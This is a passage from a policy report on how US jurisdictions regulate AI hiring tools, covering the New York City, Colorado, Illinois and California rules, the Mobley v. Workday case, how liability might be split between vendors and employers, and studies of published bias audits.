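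The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, as is each failure to give a candidate a required notice. A firm that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe up to $546,500 for the missing audit alone. A penalty that large would matter to the retailer, but only if the city noticed the violations. Researchers later found audits on very few employers' websites.

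### Colorado's retreat from risk management

Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, would have given compliance staff more to do than New York City's does. It required deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact at least once a year, and notify the attorney general if they discovered discrimination. To meet these duties, a firm would have had to look for problems on its own initiative.

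Governor Jared Polis signed the act but criticised its "complex compliance regime", and legislators later postponed its start to June 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), pressure from industry and a lawsuit by the AI company xAI led to the act's replacement. The Miami Herald reported that groups seeking to regulate AI had also criticised the act.

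On 14 May 2026 Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced the 2024 law before that law's duties took effect. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* described the new bill as having broad bipartisan support. Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026) lists the duty of reasonable care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments among the parts that legislators dropped.

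The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), it covers technology that materially influences decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Deployers have five main duties:

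- They must give notice that they use the technology. A prominent public notice is enough.
- Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, such as a rejection, they must explain the decision and the technology's role in it.
- They must let the person correct inaccurate personal data, though not opinions, predictions or scores.
- They must offer human review and reconsideration on request, "to the extent commercially reasonable".
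- They must keep records that show compliance for at least three years.

If the retailer hired 1,500 of its 30,000 applicants in Colorado and used the score in every decision, it would owe explanations to 28,500 people a year. If one in 50 of them asked for a review, its six HR staff would have about 11 reviews a week between them. The reviewer must have training, authority to change the decision and enough information about the tool. They must consider the primary evidence, such as the application itself, and must not "default to the system output". This rule addresses deference to the tool more directly than the EU AI Act does, but only for applicants who ask for a review after a rejection.

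The act does not require deployers to compare outcomes by group, so the retailer could meet all five duties without finding a gap between men and women.

Vendors must give deployers information about the tool's limitations, along with instructions for use, monitoring and human review. They must also notify deployers of updates likely to affect the tool's performance, so the retailer's compliance manager would not have to ask. If an applicant wins a discrimination case under state law, the court assigns the vendor and the deployer each their share of the fault. Neither can use a contract to pass on liability for its own discrimination, but a vendor that met its documentation duties can still use one to protect itself from liability for uses it did not intend.

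Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. A firm has 60 days to fix a fixable violation before enforcement, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. This right to fix violations expires in 2030. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time post. With so little staff time, the department will probably depend on complaints to find violations.

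### The attorney general's rules

The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page dates the first draft rules to 11 August 2026. A revised draft followed on 6 October and a public hearing on 26 October. The law requires final rules by 1 January 2027, the day the duties begin.

The main dispute is over how to tell whether a score materially influenced a decision. The October draft presumes this influence if the output concerned the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it and the outcome was consistent with it. The employer can rebut the presumption, for instance with evidence that the reviewer independently considered substantial other information. In *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the law firm Fisher Phillips concluded from the August version that a recruiter who hires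 from the top of a ranked list would trigger the presumption.

Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as an accurate tool would also trigger the presumption. The objection is reasonable, since a good reviewer and a good tool should often agree. But an employer's records rarely show whether a reviewer agreed with the tool or deferred to it, and the presumption gives the retailer an incentive to have recruiters record their reasons when they decide.

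Crenshaw also asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties. The attorney general had said only that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms came into compliance. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

Under another part of the August draft, according to Fisher Phillips, a deployer that could not explain how the AI influenced a decision would breach the duty to explain adverse outcomes. If that rule survives, the retailer would have to get an adequate explanation from its vendor before relying on the scores.

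### Illinois and California

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Employers may not use AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups in recruitment, promotion, dismissal and other employment decisions, even unintentionally. They also may not use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group, so the retailer's filter for distance from the shop would need careful checking. Employers must give notice that they use AI for these purposes, but the law does not require an audit.

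California's civil rights regulations on automated hiring took effect on 1 October 2025. They apply existing discrimination law to automated systems and require employers to keep relevant records for four years. They do not require bias testing, but a court can consider whether an employer tested its system, how good and recent the tests were, and what it did about the results. This gives the retailer a reason to look for problems and fix them, since ignoring a test's results could count against it. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, finding a problem mainly creates new obligations.

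Separate California privacy rules start on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compared them with Colorado's law in *A view from DC*, written for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The California rules cover only larger businesses and those that handle or sell a lot of personal information, while Colorado's law has no size threshold. They also apply only where technology substantially replaces human decision-making. A tool falls outside the rules if a person understands its output, analyses it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. The rules would probably cover the retailer, because it leaves low-scoring files unopened.

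A business covered by these rules must generally let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal it to a human. A hiring tool is exempt from this requirement if the employer uses it only to assess ability to do the job, and if it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer can hardly know that its tool qualifies without testing whether it works and whether it discriminates.

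| Rules | Start | Must the employer test for bias? | Must it tell applicants? | Who can bring a case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | Yes, every year | Yes, 10 business days ahead | The city |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | January 2027 | No | Yes, and explain rejections | The attorney general |
| Illinois, Human Rights Act | January 2026 | No | Yes | The state and individuals |
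| California, civil rights rules | October 2025 | No, but tests can be evidence | No specific duty | The state and individuals |
| California, privacy rules | January 2027 | Not directly, but an exception depends on it | Yes | The state |

The last column covers breaches of the rules themselves. In all of these places, applicants can also sue under ordinary discrimination law.

### The federal position

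Federal law prohibits some unintentional discrimination in hiring. The Supreme Court accepted this theory of liability, called disparate impact, in 1971, and Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. An applicant must first show that a particular practice disadvantages a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Even if the employer succeeds, the applicant can win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with less discriminatory results.

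In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The order could not repeal the statute, so applicants can still sue. But they can expect much less federal help with complaints about biased algorithms, and finding such bias usually takes data and statistics that a single applicant does not have.

The administration has also opposed state AI laws. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes Executive Order 14365 as setting up a process to discourage, challenge and potentially override them. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) reports that the December 2025 order also established an AI Litigation Task Force, and that a proposed national framework for legislation followed in March 2026. An executive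 order cannot by itself cancel a state law, which requires an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block Colorado's 2024 AI act, making six claims under the First Amendment and other parts of the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The Justice Department intervened in support of xAI. It argued that Colorado violated equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintended disparate impact while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. A broad ruling accepting the first part of that argument could threaten other laws that push employers to correct unequal results.

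The parties then agreed to a pause. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that a magistrate judge barred penalties and investigations for violations up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned injunction motion. The order also covers replacement legislation. xAI had 28 days after Colorado adopted new legislation or rules to file that motion or amend its complaint, according to HR Dive (2026).

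The replacement dropped the duty of care that the Justice Department had attacked, which weakens the equal-protection argument against the new law. Still, the attorney general may be unable to act on violations in the first weeks of 2027 unless the court has ruled or lifted its order by then. In November 2026, Zweifel-Keegan nevertheless treated 1 January as firms' compliance deadline.

*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July that a new federal proposal specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed. State discrimination law still applies to employers during this uncertainty, even if they are tempted to delay spending on compliance.

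### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California could make software vendors directly liable for hiring discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday, a large vendor of HR systems, and was repeatedly rejected. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

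Federal employment discrimination law mainly covers employers, employment agencies and their agents. Workday argued that it was none of these and only supplied software that its customers controlled. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency but allowed the case to continue on the theory that it was the employers' agent. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday's tools the traditional hiring task of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. An employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants has not delegated that task.

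This decision concerned only whether the allegations were sufficient. In May 2025 the judge preliminarily allowed the age claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over can join. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period at issue. Preliminary approval requires less evidence than a trial, and Workday could later ask the court to break up the group. The judge had not decided whether the tools discriminated or whether Workday was in fact an agent.

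Employers would remain responsible under this theory, because an employer can be liable for what its agent does. Applicants could also sue the vendor, which has records from many employers. Those records could reveal a pattern too small to see at any single customer, including the retailer that rejected the applicant. Vendors would also have a stronger reason to test their tools on customers' real applicants and to warn those customers when the results look wrong.

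## Theory: the arguments for and against relying on deployers

Whatever the courts decide about Workday, lawmakers leave most of the daily work of monitoring a hiring tool to the employer. Supporters of this approach argue that the deployer knows the context in which the tool operates, sees the people it affects, and can stop using it. They also argue that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost, which they often take to be the deployer.

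### Regulating uses or models

The same premises support a broader position, that governments should regulate how people use AI more than how companies develop it. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defended it in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its benefits and risks to come mainly from deployment. A company that builds a general-purpose model, they argue, cannot know every setting in which customers will use it, so it cannot manage the risks of each one. They would usually place control at the lowest possible level, with deployers and end users.

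They give "deployers and developers", rather than deployers alone, the main responsibility for preventing accidents, and they support transparency rules for developers. They also criticise laws that label a whole field such as hiring as high-risk, because risk may vary more between tasks within a field than between fields. The EU partly avoids this problem by leaving tasks such as scheduling interviews out of its high-risk category.

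In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan objected to restrictions on companies that are not directly responsible for a harm. Their main examples were cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a criminal misuses someone else's product. A vendor whose scoring tool ranks women too low is much more directly responsible for the harm. The essay also concedes that schools, hospitals and small businesses lack the capacity to defend themselves against AI-assisted cyberattacks. Organisations that need outside help to protect their computers will probably need help to test a hiring algorithm too.

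The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has also argued for use-based regulation, and as an investor in AI companies it has a financial interest in lighter rules for developers. *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* (Perault and McCune, 2025) made the case on behalf of start-ups. a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* (2026) called for applying existing criminal, civil rights and consumer protection law to anyone who uses AI to break the law, and for giving enforcement agencies enough resources. This approach would not require the retailer to appoint an overseer or count its results by group. It relies on punishing harm afterwards, so somebody still has to discover the harm.

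### Context, contact and the power to stop

The retailer knows things about its hiring that the vendor does not, such as HR's distance filter and the regional manager's use of the tool for warehouse jobs. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) agree in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that vendors cannot anticipate all their customers' uses. But they point out that managing risk also requires knowing how the vendor built and tested the system, and customers rarely know this. They conclude that in many cases no single company knows enough about both the system and its use to assess the risks reliably.

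They also doubt that customers always choose the right tool. A vendor can describe a customer's problem so that its own product seems the obvious solution. The retailer's HR office may have bought a ranking tool without asking whether a shorter application form with two screening questions would have been enough.

Deployers see the people affected in some uses but not in others. If the scheduling program takes away a worker's Saturday shifts, her shop manager sees her every week and she can complain. With the scoring tool, the applicants most likely to be harmed are those whose files nobody opens. If the retailer interviews 3,000 of its 30,000 applicants, it never meets the other 27,000, so its recruiters judge the tool almost entirely by the applicants it scored highly.

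The retailer can stop using the tool, but its HR team would then have to read the applications itself. Reading 2,500 applications a month at five minutes each would take about 208 hours, or 35 hours for each of the six people in HR. They could probably manage that for a month or two. If the company had cut the team to three after buying the tool, each would need 70 hours a month, and suspending the tool would be much harder. The vendor can stop the tool more widely. Cobbe and colleagues note that vendors commonly reserve the right in their service agreements to change or withdraw a service, so a vendor could switch off a faulty feature for every customer on the same day.

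### What the vendor knows

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a company cannot see. A company generally knows the businesses it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones they deal with in turn. The retailer knows its vendor, but the vendor may rent its language model from a second company, which may run the model on a third company's servers. If the second company updates the model, applicants' scores could change even though the vendor has not changed its own code, and the retailer might not know that the second company exists.

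Faults can also pass down the supply chain. If a face recognition service performs badly on some groups, every product that relies on it has the same weakness. Customers may notice the fault only when something behaves oddly, and may then struggle to tell which company caused it.

Contracts make this worse. According to Cobbe and colleagues, vendors typically offer smaller customers standard, take-it-or-leave-it terms and disclaim responsibility for what happens through the service. Many also call themselves data "processors", which under EU data protection law means that they act only on the customer's instructions and have fewer duties. Some do this even when they use customers' data to improve their own products. EU courts judge a vendor's role by the facts, not the contract, but a customer would need a lawsuit or a regulator's investigation to benefit. A retailer with 60 shops might negotiate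 access to test results, but a chain of five cafés almost certainly could not.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why knowledge of a risk fails to reach the user. Suppliers may withhold it as commercially confidential, they may not know that they created a risk, or the risk may arise only when several companies' systems interact. A disclosure law would help with confidentiality but would do little about a risk that no supplier has noticed.

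Most of this is reasoning about how the market works, supported by few measurements. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that researchers had documented relatively little about which companies supply which others. Nobody yet knows how many employers are in the retailer's position, or how often vendors refuse customers who ask for test results.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The argument about cost comes from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi. He proposed that the law should put the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the accidents it prevents. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) proposed that courts ask which party was better placed to compare the cost of the accident with the cost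 of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison.

American courts often use a different test in negligence cases, the Hand formula, named after the judge Learned Hand. A party is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden (B) is smaller than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L):

**B < P × L**

This can leave a hiring tool untested. Suppose a vendor sells its tool to 500 employers, and each year there is a 10% chance that the tool develops a bias, which would cost applicants at each employer €300,000 in lost wages. The expected loss is €30,000 a year per employer. An employer could prevent its own applicants' loss by paying a statistician €40,000 a year.

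| | One employer | Vendor, for all 500 employers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of testing (B) | €40,000 | €500,000 |
| Expected loss (P × L) | €30,000 | €15 million |
| Careless not to test? | No | Yes |

An employer that skips the test is not careless. Strict liability, which makes a party pay for harm even if it took reasonable care, would not persuade an employer to test either, because the expected compensation is €30,000 and the statistician costs €40,000. The vendor could protect all the applicants for a small fraction of the expected loss.

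Supporters of deployer liability can reasonably reply that employers who had to pay for the harm would pay the vendor an extra €1,000 each for a tested tool, which would cover the whole €500,000. The market would then pass the duty to the right company without a law. But this works only if employers know about the risk, can tell a tested tool from an untested one, and can negotiate terms. The supply chain problems make all three difficult, especially for small firms.

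The cheapest avoider also changes with the type of failure. *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that changing a design once often costs less than having every user be constantly careful. It reaches the opposite conclusion about malicious users, because they can avoid the harm by not causing it. The regional manager who misuses the tool for warehouse jobs may mean no harm, but the retailer could still easily prevent this by restricting the manager's account, whereas the vendor would have to police every customer.

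Segal (2026) argues in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead* that the concept now misleads courts, because the person nearest the injury, such as a doctor, driver or loan officer, often looks like the cheapest avoider but has no real control over the system's risks. A recruiter who works from a ranked list is in much the same position.

Small firms pay the most per application for testing. A €40,000 test would cost the retailer €1.33 per application, but it would cost a firm with 400 applicants a year €100. Lawmakers can exempt small firms, as several already do in part, but applicants to those firms then lose protection. a16z makes a similar argument about start-up vendors, which cannot spread compliance costs over as many customers as large companies can. But there are far more deployers than vendors, so a duty that each deployer must carry out separately costs more in total. In the invented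 example, 500 separate tests would cost €20 million.

### How many applicants a test needs

Money is not the only obstacle. Many employers have too few applicants to detect a gap even if they hire a good statistician.

Suppose a tool selects 20% of men and 14% of women who are equally qualified, so the true impact ratio is 0.70. An employer has 200 applicants of each sex. It expects the tool to select 40 men and 28 women, but the actual numbers will vary by chance. The standard error, a measure of how much the difference between the two rates typically varies, is about 3.7 percentage points:

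√(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 200 + 0.14 × 0.86 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.037

A standard 5% test raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no real difference. With 200 applicants in each group, it detects a gap only if the observed difference is more than about 7.4 points. The true difference is 6 points, so the test detects it only about 36% of the time.

With 2,000 applicants of each sex, the standard error falls to about 1.2 points and the threshold to 2.3, so the test almost always detects the gap. An employer needs about 600 applicants of each sex for an 80% chance of detecting it.

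Under the four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, whatever the sample size. In small samples, the rule detects more real gaps than a significance test at the 5% level, but it also produces many more false alarms.

| Chance of each result | 200 of each sex | 2,000 of each sex |
|---|---|---|
| The 5% test detects a real gap (20% against 14%) | 36% | Over 99% |
| The ratio is below 0.8 when that gap is real | 72% | 97% |
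| The ratio is below 0.8 when both true rates are 20% | 26% | Under 0.1% |

The retailer has about 15,000 applicants of each sex a year, easily enough to test the company as a whole, but testing single shops or small groups is harder. Each of its 60 shops receives about 500 applications, perhaps 250 from each sex. Even if men and women had the same 20% chance of selection everywhere, about 13 shops would show a selection-rate ratio below 0.8 by chance, so a shop with a real problem would be hard to pick out. An ethnic group that makes up 1% of applicants provides only 300 people a year across the company, and fewer if some decline to state their ethnicity.

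A firm with 400 applicants a year would need three years to collect 600 of each sex, and by then the vendor would probably have updated the software several times. Large employers can test a tool themselves, at least for the biggest groups, but smaller ones mostly cannot, however careful their compliance staff are. Only the vendor could have enough data to do it for all of them. One year's records from 100 firms with 400 applicants each would cover 20,000 applicants of each sex.

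Pooling through the vendor would require customers to share their final decisions and cut-offs as well as the scores, and applicants to state their sex or ethnicity. The vendor would also need to compare men and women within each customer's records before combining the results, because simple totals can hide a gap at one customer. All the records would have to come from the same version of the software.

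EU law is an obstacle to pooled tests for ethnic bias, because the new permission to test for bias does not let a deployer share sensitive data with anyone else. The technical obstacles are smaller, since many vendors already process customers' data on their own servers and some use it to improve their products. Incentives are harder to fix, because a vendor that finds a bias has commercial reasons to correct it quietly, and employers that relied on the old version might never learn that they should reopen past decisions. A pooled test would protect applicants much better if the vendor had to tell its customers the result and an outside body could check it.

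Even a perfect pool would reveal only faults in the product, so the retailer would still have to check its own settings. A gap in either set of results would need further investigation, because real groups of applicants may differ in their qualifications.

### Compliance on paper

A firm that has enough data may still satisfy the law without using that data. Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, studied how employers responded to civil rights legislation. *Organizations and Law*, an episode of the podcast Talking About Organizations on her articles of 1992 and 1999, reports that employers first responded in many different ways. Some measures then gained legitimacy because they were visible signs of an effort against discrimination, and other organisations copied them. Internal grievance procedures were a leading example.

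In her book *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argued that courts then came to accept such procedures as evidence of compliance, often without examining whether they worked. She called this process "legal endogeneity", meaning that organisations help to define what the law requires of them. *Let's Talk* (2019), an essay that applies her book to financial regulation, lists three factors that encourage symbolic compliance:

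- The law is ambiguous.
- It has no clear measure of outcomes.
- Intermediaries such as lawyers and consultants interpret it for organisations.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act fits this description well, since it does not define the competence overseers need or require a comparison of outcomes by group. Law firms and software companies have a strong incentive to sell templates that promise compliance. An inspector could find all the retailer's documents in order even if nobody there had counted its results by group.

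A clear measure does little good if it measures the wrong thing or has no consequences. New York City sets a clear measure, but the standard audit can miss a gap at the employer's actual cut-off, and no result requires the employer to change anything.

Edelman's evidence comes from American employers and civil rights law, so applying it to AI is an analogy. Symbolic measures can also become real. A compliance manager appointed for appearances still has a title and a right to ask questions, and may start to use them. Evidence on how data protection officers work in practice is a closer test of this. Vendors can comply on paper too, though a regulator can examine a few hundred vendors more thoroughly than tens of thousands of employers.

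### The case for duties on developers

Some failures are invisible to any single customer, however large. If many employers use the same tool and it wrongly ranks an applicant low, she may be rejected for every job she applies for, while each employer sees only one rejection among thousands. Mobley alleges something like this against Workday. Only the vendor could connect the rejections. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that a weakness in a widely used model can affect every product built on it, although their remedy is more competition between models.

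Developers may not look for such failures unprompted. Kolt (2024) argues that leading AI companies face heavy pressure to outpace competitors and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harms their systems cause. A hiring vendor has a similar incentive problem, because the people its tool harms are not its customers. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a December 2026 report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. This adds to the case for having specialists test systems before release.

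The best argument against developer duties applies mainly to general-purpose models. According to *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025), generative AI is a poor target for regulation because it is general and adaptable, and good evaluations of it are hard to design. A chatbot company cannot test its product on every job for which a recruiter might use it to rank candidates. The company that sold the retailer its scoring tool does not have this problem, since it designed the tool for recruitment and knows what a fair result would look like.

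### Ways to share the duties

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* would divide responsibility according to each company's knowledge, control, contribution to the risk and capacity to prevent harm, without reducing the user's responsibility. Colorado's new law similarly divides fault between vendor and deployer in state discrimination cases. Dividing responsibility this way is fair in principle, but courts would usually do it after the harm, and the vendor would hold most of the evidence. This approach also gives the retailer's compliance manager little idea which checks to make beforehand.

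Segal would concentrate liability on the "best algorithmic risk governor", the party best placed to observe, evaluate and control risk across the whole system. Signs that a party fits this description include control over the training data, the model's design and monitoring, and the ability to see results across the population. For most hiring tools, that party would be the vendor. But a retailer using such a tool, if it had little liability, would have less reason to examine its own cut-off and filters, which the vendor may know nothing about.

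Other proposals make developers pay more readily for harm, but few fit a rejected applicant:

- Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, favours product liability, which concentrates on defects in the product. An essay on the legal site Lawfare objects that this draws attention away from the people who made the decisions, and prefers to ask whether developers were negligent. In hiring, it may also be hard to say whether an unequal ranking is a defect.
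- Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, would apply strict liability to developers of the most advanced AI, as the law does to people who use dynamite or keep tigers. An ordinary hiring tool is unlikely to count as abnormally dangerous.
- Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, proposes a compensation scheme for physical harm, modelled on workers' compensation, but reaches a different conclusion about financial and legal AI. A lost job is closer to the second group.
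- Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would let people recover for economic or emotional injury when a general-purpose model behaves much like a person committing serious wrongdoing. Biased ranking might qualify, but a small, unintended gap in scores would be a difficult case.

A more modest aim is better information. Cobbe and colleagues suggest tracking data as it moves between companies, and "know your customer" checks like those banks make, so that vendors learn what their customers intend to do. They admit that such checks reveal only one or two steps of the chain. The retailer could also answer honestly when it signs the contract, then change how it uses the system a year later.

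It may be more practical to assign each check to whoever can see the failure.

| Failure | Who is better placed to see it |
|---|---|
| Bias in the product | The vendor, with pooled data |
| Bias from a cut-off or filter | The deployer, if it has enough applicants |
| Poor accuracy | Neither alone: the deployer sees how its hires perform, and the vendor can compare employers |
| Decline over time | The vendor after an update, the deployer after a change in its applicants |
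| Use outside the intended purpose | The deployer |
| Staff deferring to the output | The deployer, though the vendor's logs may show how rarely recruiters override scores |

This division would leave deployers with duties that a compliance manager could realistically carry out, and it would spare small firms tests that they have too little data to run. It is weakest when a system's performance declines over time. If fewer women pass the cut-off in March, the vendor can blame the retailer's expansion into a new region while the retailer blames the vendor's February update, and neither has the records to settle the dispute alone. The two firms could agree by contract who investigates and what each must disclose, but firms that buy on standard terms would need the law to require that clause.

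## Field checks: employers and public agencies in New York

Dividing duties between vendors and deployers works only if deployers do their part. New York City's hiring audit law provides an early test of whether they do, because since July 2023 employers have had to publish audits of the hiring tools it covers. Researchers have searched employers' websites for these audits, and state auditors have reviewed the city's enforcement. Their work mainly concerns the first two steps of the detection chain, knowing that a tool is in use and testing it. Because their work measures published paperwork, it cannot show how much harm employers prevented.

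### The first count

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) recruited 155 Cornell University students to search as job seekers would. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students looked for audits and notices on the websites of 391 employers and on their LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked what the students found and emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

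| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The documents were hard to find even for trained searchers, who clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit. Some employers put them in the website's footer and others in a list of frequently asked questions. Few applicants would search that long, so the published audits probably alert hardly anyone to a problem.

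The sample came mostly from employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so it reflects professional jobs better than shop work. The students also did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

### Why a missing audit may not be a breach

Because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether an employer has broken the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" and list seven possible explanations:

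- The employer does not use an automated hiring tool.
- It uses one but has not heard of the law.
- It has decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law does not cover its tool.
- It is still looking for an auditor or waiting for one.
- It has an audit but has chosen not to publish it.
- It notifies applicants by email or post.
- It has published the documents somewhere hard to find.

An outside observer cannot tell whether an employer has no covered tool, emails its notices, keeps using a covered tool while it waits for an auditor, or is hiding its audit. Only the last two are violations of the law.

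Nobody knows how many audits the students would have found if every covered employer had complied. In SHRM's survey two years later, 27% of respondents' organisations used AI in recruiting. If the same share of the 267 employers with New York openings did, that would be about 72 employers, and the 14 published audits would cover about a fifth of them. But SHRM's figure would include tools the law doesn't cover, so the share of covered employers that published could be much higher.

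Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. To judge this correctly, an employer must know which tools its recruiters use and how much weight they give the scores. The replies do not show whether those employers had checked. One company said that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs because of the law. Its compliance process clearly led to a decision, although human recruiters may be no fairer than the tool.

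Some evidence also suggests that employers withhold bad results. Several auditors told interviewers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer had removed its audit from its website before the students began searching. An archived copy shows impact ratios below the four-fifths benchmark for two demographic groups. The employer did not answer the researchers, and it may have stopped using the tool. Still, employers have a reason to hide such results, since a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fines.

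### What auditors could obtain

For that companion study, *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023. Most carried out audits or helped employers prepare for them. Not every auditor who had published an audit agreed to take part.

Vendors were a major obstacle because the law binds the employer, but the vendor often holds the data. One interviewee called getting vendors to cooperate one of the biggest barriers to compliance and said they had to be aggressive to get the data. Two others said that non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers had blocked access. The retailer's compliance manager would therefore need to negotiate access for an auditor before HR signs the licence, while the vendor still wants the sale.

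Some employers had never collected data on sex or ethnicity and concluded that their tools could not be biased. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women, because about half of Americans are. Interviewees also said that auditors still guessed applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names, which the city's rules forbid.

Some interviewees described how employers reacted to bad audit results, which is evidence about the third step of the chain, recognising a problem. One compared the process to the stages of grief, with clients first insisting that they must have supplied the wrong data, then despairing, and eventually accepting the result. Another said that some clients shared little data until the first results revealed a problem, and then gave full access. These clients had commissioned an audit, and employers that never did may react differently.

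An audit can also help inside the firm. One interviewee said the audit left the client with a single document describing its AI system. Another said such a document showed staff that they were entitled to a say in how the company used AI. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to do good by making employers pause, record results and discuss what their tools do. Neither study measured how often this happened.

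The rules leave auditors a lot of freedom. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that a dishonest auditor could easily pick rows of data that gave excellent results. For some early audits, employers used another of their own departments, on the grounds that it was independent.

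In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) warn that auditors rely on data supplied by the company they audit and have little means of checking it. The population figures in some published audits led them to suspect that the data did not come from New York. They propose that regulators repeat a small, random share of audits in depth, running the system alongside the developer and the auditor. Employers who supplied false data would then risk being caught. Both work at Eticas.ai, which sells bias-auditing software, so they have a commercial interest in stricter rules.

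They also object that an audit of the tool's scores doesn't cover what happens after scoring. The audit could show that men and women score equally well even if the retailer's recruiters then interviewed fewer of the women. Someone would have to follow applicants through to the final hiring decision to find that gap.

### What the published audits contain

The 18 audits in the Cornell study included only 13 different reports, because some employers had posted the same report as their vendor. These reports contained 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. Wright and colleagues also put the share above 0.8 at 96%, which does not match this count. They suspected that employers were more likely to publish good results.

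A later, larger study looks less favourable. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports posted by 31 employers and vendors. The audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had a ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

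The two results are closer than they look. An audit that covers two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and all 14 combinations contains 23 ratios. If 2.3% of ratios were low, as in the Cornell study, and they occurred at random, about 40% of such audits would contain at least one low ratio. An employer that sees a low ratio in its audit needs someone who can tell a real problem from a chance result, and the law does not require the auditor to help with this.

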